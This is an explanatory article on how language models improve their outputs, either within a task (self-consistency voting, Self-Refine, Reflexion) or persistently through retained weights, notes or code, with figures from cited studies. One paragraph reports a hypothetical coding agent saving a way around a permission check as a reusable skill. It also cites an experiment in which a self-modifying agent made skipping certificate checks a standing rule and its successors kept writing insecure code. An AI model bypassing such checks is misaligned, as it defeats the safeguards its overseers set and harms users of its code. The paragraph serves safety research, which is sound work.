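# Persistent self-improvement versus inference-time self-correction in language models

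## What is an episode, and what can a language model carry out of it?

In research on language models, "self-improvement" refers to methods that use a model's own output, or feedback on that output, to improve results. The term covers two processes. In inference-time self-correction, a model drafts an answer, criticises it or samples alternatives, and returns a better one without changing the underlying system. In persistent self-improvement, work on one task changes the system itself, for example its trained parameters, stored notes or program code, and later tasks run on the changed system. Recursive self-improvement, one of the oldest ideas in artificial intelligence, also requires that the retained changes help to produce more improvements.

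Published terms do little to keep these apart. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" obscure large differences in ambition. They order methods used during deployment by how long the effect lasts. A refined output lasts until the task ends, a test-time weight update lasts for a session, and changes to the software around the model can accumulate without limit. Placing a method on this scale requires knowing what parts the deployed system has and which of them are cleared when a task ends.

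### The parts of a deployed system

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. Given a text x, the model returns a probability distribution over continuations, p(y | x), and the surrounding software samples a continuation from it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because sampling is random, the same request can produce a working program on one run and a broken one on the next. Sampling does not change the weights, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes every call as a start from scratch. Apart from its weights, the model can use only what is in its context window, the finite stretch of text that it can process at once.

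The prompt is the text that the software puts into the context window: the developer's instructions, the user's request and anything else the task needs. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools that let it open files, execute code and react to the results. The harness is everything around the model that makes the loop work, including the prompts, the tools, the control code and often a memory store. *Agent Memory* (2026) describes such stores as external records that an agent can extend, summarise or rewrite from session to session. A stored note affects the model only when the harness copies it back into the context window.

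| Part | Contents | Effect of an ordinary reset |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Parameters set in training | None |
| Sampling | Settings for drawing tokens, and the random draws | Settings stay; the draws start afresh |
| Context window | Conversation, drafts, tool output, error messages | Empties it |
| Standing prompt | Instructions that the harness loads at every start | None |
| Memory store | Notes, past cases, user preferences | None, if the reset does not wipe the store |
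| Harness code | Tools, control loop, stopping rules | None |

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) makes the same distinction in terms of memory, using a framework that borrows from older models of the mind. Working memory holds information for the current task and persists between model calls. Long-term memory holds experience, facts and procedures, with the procedures stored partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. In this framework, reasoning updates working memory, and only writing to long-term memory counts as learning.

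According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, every session starts with an empty context window, and two kinds of text carry over from earlier sessions. Users write instruction files, and the model writes notes for itself ("auto memory") from the corrections it receives. An instruction given only in conversation may be lost before the session ends, because the software condenses long conversations to free up space. The project's main instruction file survives this step because the software rereads it from disk.

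### Where an episode ends

An episode is one run of a system on one task, from its starting state to the point where the system discards its working state. Someone has to declare where this point, the reset boundary, lies, and the choice can decide whether a change counts as persistent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn against treating state kept between two attempts in one episode as equivalent to state that survives an independent reset, a new task or a new deployment. Their test for persistence is what remains after the context, the environment and the task's starting conditions have all been reset.

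Claude Code stores its notes on one machine, so they survive when a developer opens a new session on the same laptop but not when a benchmark starts every task on a clean machine. Whether the notes count as persistent therefore depends on where the episode ends. What carries over also depends on how the evaluator treats the environment. A coding agent works in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. If the evaluator restores the repository between tasks, any instruction file the agent saved there disappears. Otherwise, a repair from the first task may make the second one easier even though the agent has not changed.

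### Notation

Let S be the retained state, meaning everything in the system that survives the declared reset. Let x be a task, y an output, and c the working state that builds up during the episode.

A within-episode loop produces a first output y₁ from S and x, adds feedback on y₁ to c, then produces y₂ from S, x and c, and so on until it stops. Self-refinement, in which a model rewrites its own draft, works this way. Voting over several sampled answers also leaves S unchanged. After the reset, the next task x′ starts with the same S and an empty c. If the environment has also been reset, each possible answer to x′ has the same probability as if the earlier episode had never happened. The next score may still be higher, but only because of sampling luck or an easier task.

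A persistent change replaces S with a new state:

S′ = U(S, e)

Here e is the record of one or more episodes, and U is the improver, the procedure that proposes and selects changes to the system. U may be a training run, a routine that writes notes, or an agent that edits code. A recursive process also changes the improver:

U′ = R(U, S, e)

R is whatever procedure revises U into U′. The process is recursive only if U′ then produces the next state, S″ = U′(S′, e′). *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines the test for recursion as whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement comes about.

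None of these equations includes a measure of performance. Improvement is the separate claim that J(S′) > J(S), where J(S) is expected performance on a declared set of tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, make this distinction at both levels: a system can retain state without performing better as a result, and an editable improver need not become more effective.

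A heritable gain is an improvement that a later version of the system receives, uses and still benefits from. Each condition can fail separately, and the Claude Code documentation contains an example of each failure. The software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index at the start of a conversation, whichever comes first, so an entry past that limit stays on disk but isn't in the next session's opening context. Instructions that do load serve as context and aren't enforced, so the model may read a rule and not follow it. Anthropic also offers an audit that looks for, among other things, instructions written for older models, which a newer model may follow without benefit.

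Harm can persist in the same way. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it and keeps nothing, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well and applies it in later work. Roesner and Kohno (2026) produced something close to this in an experiment. They gave a self-modifying agent a contaminated benchmark whose tasks used self-signed security certificates, and the agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors kept writing insecure code for harmless held-out tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

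### One agent, four changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinctions with an imagined coding agent that keeps submitting patches (proposed code changes) without testing them. This fault can be fixed in four ways, and the goal of the task, the external criteria for accepting a change and the budget are the same in each.

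The smallest repair is a reminder to run the tests, used only for the current submission. It may well improve this patch, but the reminder is in c and S does not change, so the agent starts its next task with the same habit as before.

Alternatively, the agent can revise the prompt it uses to carry out tasks. It drafts an instruction to test before submitting, tries the new prompt on held-out coding tasks, which played no part in choosing the change, and keeps the prompt if the results are good enough. This changes S to S′ but leaves the weights and the improver the same. Later episodes will contain more test runs, which may also change the experience available for future updates. Users of coding agents make this sort of change by hand. Anthropic gives "Run npm test before committing" as an example of a well-worded line for an instruction file (the command runs a JavaScript project's tests).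 When a person writes the line, the change persists, but the system has not improved itself.

A third repair changes the agent's training. Suppose the agent's model periodically trains on records of the agent's past work. The system can rewrite the rule that selects those records so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. In the example, the system proposes one new rule based on failure counts, does a trial training run, and judges the rule by the resulting agent. The system retains a rule about what later versions will learn from. The present agent may keep submitting untested patches until the next round of training, because the change is in U and reaches S only through a later update.

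The deepest repair changes how the system revises its selection rules. The new procedure searches over several candidate rules instead of adjusting a rule directly from failure counts, as the old one did. This is a change to R, and it improves a patch only if the procedure finds better rules, those rules select better data, and training on that data produces an agent that tests its work. Gathering evidence takes more work at each level. One submission is enough to show whether the reminder worked, and a set of held-out tasks is enough to test the retained instruction. Testing a selection rule requires a training run, and testing a new revision procedure requires whole trial cycles of improvement, compared on the same total budget.

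Pu and colleagues use different letters. Their h, the policy that carries out tasks, corresponds to S here. Their B, the "inductive bias", covers the choices that govern learning and belongs to U. Their U, the function that revises B, corresponds to R. Like Han and colleagues, they classify a component by its use, not its location. The test instruction and the selection rule could both be a few lines of text in the same folder, but the instruction governs how the agent works and the rule governs how it learns. The two groups disagree about where recursion begins. Han and colleagues would count it as recursion if the system revised a selection rule and then used it in later training, while Pu and colleagues also require a change to the procedure that revises such rules.

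### "The next time": two definitions of learning

Herbert Simon (1983), in *Why Should Machines Learn?*, defined learning as "changes in the system that are adaptive", meaning that they let it do the same task, or others from the same population, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". *On Rationality and Learning* (Doyle, 1988), the source for the wording used here, quotes this as one of two good and widely known definitions. The definition explicitly requires persistence, since the change has to be in the system and the benefit has to appear on a later occasion. The retained instruction therefore counts as learning if it makes later patches better, but the one-off reminder does not.

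Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, now standard in teaching, is that a program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T, measured by P, improves with E. The definition does not specify where the effect of the experience must be stored, or for how long. If a user puts solved examples into a prompt and accuracy on T rises with the number of examples, the program has learned from E by Mitchell's wording, even though S is unchanged and the gain vanishes with the prompt. A coding agent that reads a failed test and corrects its patch arguably qualifies as well. Mitchell was presumably thinking of programs that store what they learn. Pu and colleagues, who build on his definition, make storage a requirement by defining their h, B and U as the components retained at the end of each cycle.

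Simon's phrase "next time" has no definite meaning until we specify a reset boundary, which determines what belongs to the system and when the next occasion begins. If the system includes the context window, a second draft in the same conversation is already a "next time", and self-correction counts as learning.

A lasting improvement isn't always learning, either. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, objected to Simon that a new razor blade makes every later shave better, yet nobody would call changing the blade learning. Similarly, a supplier might install a newer model underneath an agent. S changes and later tasks go better, but the agent's experience, the e in U(S, e), contributed nothing. Scott also pointed out that a reader who finds out that the author was born on a Tuesday has learned something, though it is hard to think of a task that the knowledge would improve. He therefore preferred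 to define learning as building a retrievable representation of past interactions, which requires retention but not improvement. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, also discussed in the paper, is a difficult case for any definition that requires both. After learning from games against weak opponents, it played worse against strong ones, so whether its retained change was an improvement depended on which opponents were used to test it.

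## How do self-refinement, reflection and self-consistency work?

Much of the research on inference-time self-correction builds on three methods that appeared between March 2022 and March 2023. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it on the next try. Chen and colleagues trace the standard loop of generating, criticising and revising to Self-Refine and Reflexion. The three methods differ in what they put in the working state c, which is where any gain has to come from because none of them changes the weights.

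### Self-consistency: many samples, one vote

In early 2022, researchers often used chain-of-thought prompting to get language models to solve word problems. The prompt contains a few worked solutions, and the model imitates them by writing out its reasoning before its answer. Researchers usually combined this with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces a single line of reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced greedy decoding but kept the same prompt.

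Their software samples m outputs with enough randomness to make them differ. Output i consists of a reasoning path rᵢ and a final answer aᵢ. A parser picks out the answer, which in arithmetic is the first number after the words "The answer is", and ignores the path. The method then returns

â = arg max over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where i runs from 1 to m, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if output i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not. The sum is therefore the number of votes for a.

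One example from Wang and colleagues asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled reasoning paths reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting 20 and 15 from 60, the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct reasoning paths, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

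In the main experiment, each of four language models generated 40 outputs per question, and the results were averaged over ten runs and compared with greedy decoding. The largest model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, improved from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It gained much less on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rising from 79.0% to 80.7%. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Accuracy levelled off quickly as the number of outputs grew, and the paper suggests that 5 or 10 are enough for most of the gain.

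Drawing more outputs accounts for only part of the gain from voting. When Wang and colleagues drew the same number of outputs from GPT-3 but kept the one the model gave the highest probability, accuracy rose much less. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that output, adjusted for length, did not help either. PaLM scored 74.1% with weights and 74.4% without, because it gave its right and wrong solutions nearly equal probabilities, so the weights did little to distinguish them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared confidence-weighted votes with plain ones in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none of the weighted votes did reliably better. Plain voting is still the baseline in new work such as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026).

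Voting requires a way to decide whether two outputs agree, so Wang and colleagues restricted it to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. It also checks only the final answer. In another of their examples, two sampled reasoning paths correctly denied that Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, but gave slightly wrong population figures.

### The arithmetic of a vote

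Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority of five is right when three, four or five samples are right. The formula comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions that *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses to justify a vote among classifiers:

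P = Σ C(5, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 3, 4, 5
 = 0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778 ≈ 0.68

C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the five samples are right. With 41 samples the probability is about 0.90, and it approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

The model's chance of being right on a single sample is still 0.6, because the distribution p(y | x) depends on the weights and the prompt, and counting finished outputs changes neither. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate of the model's answer distribution, which means it estimates the distribution by repeated random sampling. More samples identify the most probable answer more reliably, but they don't make it more probable. If the same question comes back after the reset, a single sample is still right with probability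 0.6, and getting back to 0.68 requires five new samples.

After the reset, only the weights, the worked examples in the prompt and the voting rule in the harness remain, and all of these were there before the first question. The sampled paths and the tally disappear with the context c unless someone saves them. Wang and colleagues proposed, as future work, using voted answers as training data, which would change the weights.

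With two possible answers, majority voting makes a model that is usually wrong even less accurate. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, a vote of five is right with probability 0.32, and more votes make it worse. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if each sample is right less than half the time, because a large vote returns the model's most probable answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. Voting still finds the right answer if the errors are spread over many different wrong answers, but not if one particular mistake has a probability of 0.4.

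On a mixed set of questions, accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a test has two possible answers per question, and each sample is right with probability 0.85 on the easy half and 0.4 on the hard half. A single sample scores 62.5% on average. A vote of five raises the easy half to 97% and lowers the hard half to 32%, for an average of 64.5%. With unlimited votes, every easy question comes out right and every hard one wrong, so the score drops to 50%. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this pattern in experiments and also attributed it to the mixture of easy and hard questions. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* is therefore wrong to list steady improvement with more samples as a general property of the method. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science questions it tested.

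### Why correlated errors spoil the gain

The figure of 0.68 assumes independent errors. If the five samples always agreed, the majority would be right with probability 0.6, the same as a single sample. Real samples fall somewhere in between. Samples for one question don't affect each other, but they all come from the same weights and the same prompt. If the wording of the question misleads the model, every sample is less likely to be correct.

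*Odds Law* (2026) states this as a theorem. A shared cause first sets the probability that each voter is right, and the voters then vote independently. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared cause has pushed this probability below one half. In the mixed test above, that happens on half the questions, so the error rate rises from 35.5% with five votes towards 50% with more. If shared causes make the voters less accurate but never push their probability of being right below one half, the majority still converges on the correct answer, but more slowly.

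The paper also translates correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. With γ = 0.1, the 40 samples that Wang and colleagues used would be equivalent to about eight independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to no more than ten. This equivalence describes how tightly the share of votes clusters around its average and does not directly give accuracy.

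*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* provides a practical example of majority voting, although it combines three differently prompted classifiers rather than repeated samples. All three use the same underlying model to classify speakers at council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 87.7%, one percentage point better than the best single classifier.

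Newer models may make the problem worse. Many have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi compared the two settings on five benchmarks, with 74,944 samples in total. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Wang and colleagues had found that agreement among samples correlated with accuracy, and suggested using agreement as a sign of the model's confidence. Althoubi's result makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right, though it doesn't overturn the earlier finding.

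### Self-Refine: one model in three roles

A vote is little use when many different outputs would be acceptable, as with a reply in a conversation or a more readable version of a program. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had the model work on one output instead. A single model M, with frozen weights, runs under three prompts:

1. It writes a first draft: y₁ = M(p_gen, x).
2. It comments on the current draft: fₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ).
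3. It rewrites the draft: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₁, f₁, …, yₜ, fₜ).

The second and third steps alternate. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (four in the experiments), or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. The method normally returns the last draft, but it returns the highest-scoring draft for tasks where quality went up and down between rounds.

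Each prompt contains worked examples that the researchers prepared. The feedback examples are meant to make the model's comments specific, by naming the faulty part, and actionable, by proposing a change. In one case, the model wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N, then generated feedback that described the loop as slow and brute force and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2. It used the formula in the next draft.

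Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks with three OpenAI models. These are the scores for two of them before and after refinement:

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | Preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Sentences with 20–30 required keywords | Keywords covered | 28.0 → 37.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
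| Code readability | Well-named variables | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Acronyms | Preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code speed | Programs made faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Maths problems | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The largest gain, 49.2 points for GPT-4 in dialogue, appears to measure how often the revision was preferred to the draft rather than absolute quality. The two dialogue scores for each model add up to 100, as they would if each were a share of head-to-head choices. Madaan and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judges. In their own blind comparison of 150 dialogue examples, they preferred the refined reply in 48% of cases and the direct one in 20%, and had no preference in the rest.

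Maths benefited least, because the model could not find its own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When the researchers used the correct answers to identify wrong solutions and let the model rewrite only those, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. They also examined 35 failures in maths and code. The feedback proposed a bad fix in 61% and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

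Further experiments support the view that most of the improvement comes from feedback. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On code speed, however, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so most of that score did not depend on specific feedback. The first round of refinement usually helped most. In the keyword task, the average score across the three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then to 46.7 and 49.7. When ChatGPT instead produced four separate answers without feedback, human judges preferred the refined output to all four.

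Madaan and colleagues write that keeping the earlier drafts and comments in the prompt lets the model "learn from past mistakes". These are all mistakes on the current input. The drafts and comments make up c, and the reset removes them, leaving the model, the three prompts and the stopping rule as they were before the task. If the next user asks for the sum of a different series, the model is as likely as before to start with a slow loop, and it has to criticise that loop without the earlier comments.

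### Reflexion: a note for the next attempt

Self-Refine revises a text, but an agent that acts in a simulated house or searches an encyclopedia cannot edit its past actions, and it may take dozens of them before it learns that it has failed. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023) lets the agent start again with advice based on its failed attempts. An actor, a language model with access to the environment, attempts the task, and an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt, the result and any earlier reflections, and writes a short reflection on what to do differently. The harness adds this reflection to a memory, resets the environment and starts the next attempt with the memory in the prompt.

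The source of the evaluation depends on the task. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the simulator signals whether the agent has reached the goal. A simple rule ends an attempt early if the agent keeps repeating an action to no effect or takes too many steps. In HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with the reference answer. In programming, the agent writes up to six tests of its own and runs its code against them.

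The agent solved 63% of 134 household tasks on the first attempt. An agent that restarted after each failure without reflecting levelled off at 75%, while the agent with reflections solved 130 tasks, or 97%, within 12 attempts. A task counts as solved once any attempt succeeds. These figures therefore measure how well the agent does when it can keep retrying a task until the simulator reports success. They don't measure how well it would do in a house it had not seen.

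On 100 HotPotQA questions, the agent's accuracy rose from 32% to 54% over seven attempts with reflection. Plain retries did not improve the base agent's 34%, which suggests that its attempts hardly varied. When a question offers two options, the evaluator's verdict can give away the answer. One example in the paper asks which of two musicians has belonged to more bands. The agent names Pete Doherty and is told that this is wrong. On the second attempt, it counts seven bands for each man but concludes that Jonny Craig, the only name left, has belonged to more. This answer is marked correct, although the reasoning is no better than before.

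The coding results avoid this problem, because the agent sees only its own tests before it submits. Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with a single attempt by GPT-4 on sets of short programming problems:

| Problems | GPT-4, one attempt | With Reflexion | Wrong among solutions that passed the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% |
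| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% |
| LeetCode Hard, Python (40 problems) | 7.5% | 15.0% | Not reported |

Shinn and colleagues attribute the loss on MBPP Python to weak tests that let too many wrong programs through, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the tests for MBPP Rust were equally lax and the score there went up. When a wrong program passes at the first attempt, the agent submits what it would have submitted anyway, so the score doesn't fall below the baseline. The agent does worse only if it replaces a correct program with a wrong one. This could happen because 59% of the MBPP Python programs that failed the agent's own tests were correct, so the agent often tried to repair code that already worked.

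An experiment on the 50 Rust problems measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflections but no tests it solved 52%, because it had no signal to stop editing and broke working programs. With tests but no reflections it solved 60% again, and with both it solved 68%. The difference between 60% and 68% is only four programs, so the experiment is weak evidence that reflection itself helps. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the method produced no improvement, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts. It also did not help a smaller open model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it.

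### Who can read a reflection?

Only later attempts at the same task can read it. *CoMem* (2026) expresses this in a formula, in which attempt k at task x is a sample

yₖ ~ p(· | x, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁)

and every r is a reflection on an earlier failure at x. In the original experiments the memory held at most three reflections, and only one in the coding tasks.

The released code follows the same pattern. The repository that Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) published for the conference version of *Reflexion* describes the reflection as context about the agent's last attempt at the question. A review of that code, also titled *Reflexion*, found that the program keeps a separate list of reflections for each household task and copies the last three into the prompt. For coding, the program starts each new problem with an empty list, so nothing passes from one task to another in either case.

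The notes would often not transfer to other tasks anyway. In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp was, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. The agent wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug first again, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, which wouldn't help in any other room. Reflections on HotPotQA questions tend to sound more general, such as advice to research both authors or give more context, but the harness shows them to the agent only when it retries the same question.

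A reflection survives the reset of the environment between attempts at a task, and Shinn and colleagues call the store long-term memory, but it does not survive the move to the next task. With an episode defined as one run on one task, all the attempts at a task belong to a single episode, and the reflections are part of c. According to the code review, the household program also saves the reflections to a log file, and the repository's instructions state that a user can resume an interrupted run from this file. The text may therefore stay on disk indefinitely, but the program uses it only for the task that produced it and starts the next task with the same model, the same prompts and an empty memory.

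*ExpeL* (2023), a later system, collects experience by running Reflexion on a series of training tasks. Like Reflexion, it starts each task with no reflections, so it needs a separate step to extract lessons that other tasks can use.

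## How much do corrections within an episode gain?

Correction within an episode can raise scores a lot, but the largest gains usually depend on outside information or on extra attempts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the gain remains when a model has to find its own mistakes, a setting they call intrinsic self-correction. Their loop resembles Self-Refine's and runs for up to two rounds.

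### What the answer key contributes

Huang and colleagues ran the loop in two ways. In one, the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the answer was right. Earlier successes, including Reflexion's results on HotPotQA, had relied on this arrangement. In the other, the model received no such signal and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

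| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

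The key helps in two ways. The loop stops at a right answer, so the model can't change it, and the model learns when its current answer is wrong. On a multiple-choice test, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out an option, as with Reflexion's two-option questions. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. If a random guesser had two tries at each question GPT-3.5 first got wrong, choosing among the four remaining options, it would find the right answer half the time. Accuracy would rise to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached by correcting itself. For GPT-4, the same guessing would reach 91%, above the 85.5% the model achieved.

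Without the key, no score in the table improved. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the feedback request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. Some wordings lowered scores less than others, but none raised them. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of only 200 questions, or 100 for HotPotQA, so a four-point drop on GSM8K is a difference of eight answers.

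A weak first prompt can also make correction look better than it is. Huang and colleagues reran Self-Refine's keyword task with the original prompts, and refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the more detailed instructions from the feedback stage into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1.

### Where correction does work

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues applied similar objections to the wider literature. They call an experiment unrealistic if it uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as the correct answer, and unfair if it starts from needlessly poor first answers. They found no reliable evidence that a model can correct itself on general tasks when its only feedback comes from prompting a language model. They found that self-correction did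 work when reliable outside feedback was available, such as the result of executing code, when a response could be split into parts that are easier to check, or when the model had been trained on large amounts of correction data.

Kamoi and colleagues identify producing feedback as the bottleneck in self-correction. Much of the field had assumed that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. *The Self-Verification Cliff*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested this on 86 competition maths problems, sampling eight solutions for each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems, but picked a correct one for only 41.9%.

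Judgement matters less when the aim is a smoother text. Chen and colleagues report that in literary translation, across nine models and seven language pairs, refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less, and less consistently. This fits the contrast between preference and maths scores in Self-Refine. At the other extreme, a model can use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, as its evaluator. It can then repair a proof over many rounds with almost no risk of accepting a wrong one.

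The answer format also affects what a correction loop can change. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions with and without answer options. The models then revised their answers for up to five rounds, with no outside feedback. Without options, accuracy rose quickly in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or fell as the models began to replace right answers. With options, the models changed few answers, whether right or wrong. In the earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, however, GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which also has fixed options. The results may differ because Rahmani and colleagues asked for a refined answer, while Huang and colleagues asked the model to look for problems.

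Code repair has better feedback, but its gains also come early. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, another ICML 2026 paper, tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten repair attempts on four sets of programming problems. The first attempt produced 53% of the total gain, measured by the share of tests passed. Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed the same through all ten attempts when the model was given only a critique of its latest program, and about 49% did when the prompt included the full history of earlier attempts. Including the history did not raise the overall recovery rate, and it lowered the rate on the hardest problems by 7.5 percentage points.

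The problem itself was the best predictor of whether a failed program recovered. The researchers sampled five initial programs for each problem. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the other four had passed than if all five had failed. Repair therefore worked mainly on problems the model could already solve some of the time, where a fresh attempt might also have succeeded.

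### A model with two states

Whether another round of correction helps depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it breaks. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which the same model is both the controller and the system being controlled. Each answer is either correct or incorrect. The error-correction rate, κ, is the share of wrong answers that one round makes right, and the error-introduction rate, ε, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

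Let Aₜ be accuracy after t rounds. The right answers after the next round are the old ones that survive it plus the wrong ones that it repairs:

Aₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε)Aₜ + κ(1 − Aₜ)

Subtracting Aₜ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

Aₜ₊₁ − Aₜ = κ(1 − Aₜ) − εAₜ

This is positive only if

κ / ε > Aₜ / (1 − Aₜ)

With accuracy at 0.8, the right-hand side is 4. There are four right answers to break for every wrong one to fix, so the correction rate must be more than four times the introduction rate. The next table shows one loop that fails this test and one that passes it:

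| κ | ε | κ / ε | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Both loops start with 800 right answers on 1,000 questions. One round of the first loop fixes 40 of the 200 wrong answers but changes 80 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 760 right. One round of the second loop fixes 100 and changes 40 to wrong ones, which leaves 860 right.

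Accuracy stops changing when the fixes and breakages balance. Setting the change to zero gives the limit:

A* = κ / (κ + ε)

Each round multiplies the distance from A* by 1 − κ − ε, which is 0.7 for the first loop and 0.45 for the second. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. If the first loop started at 0.5 instead of 0.8, its accuracy would rise toward 0.67 instead of falling toward it.

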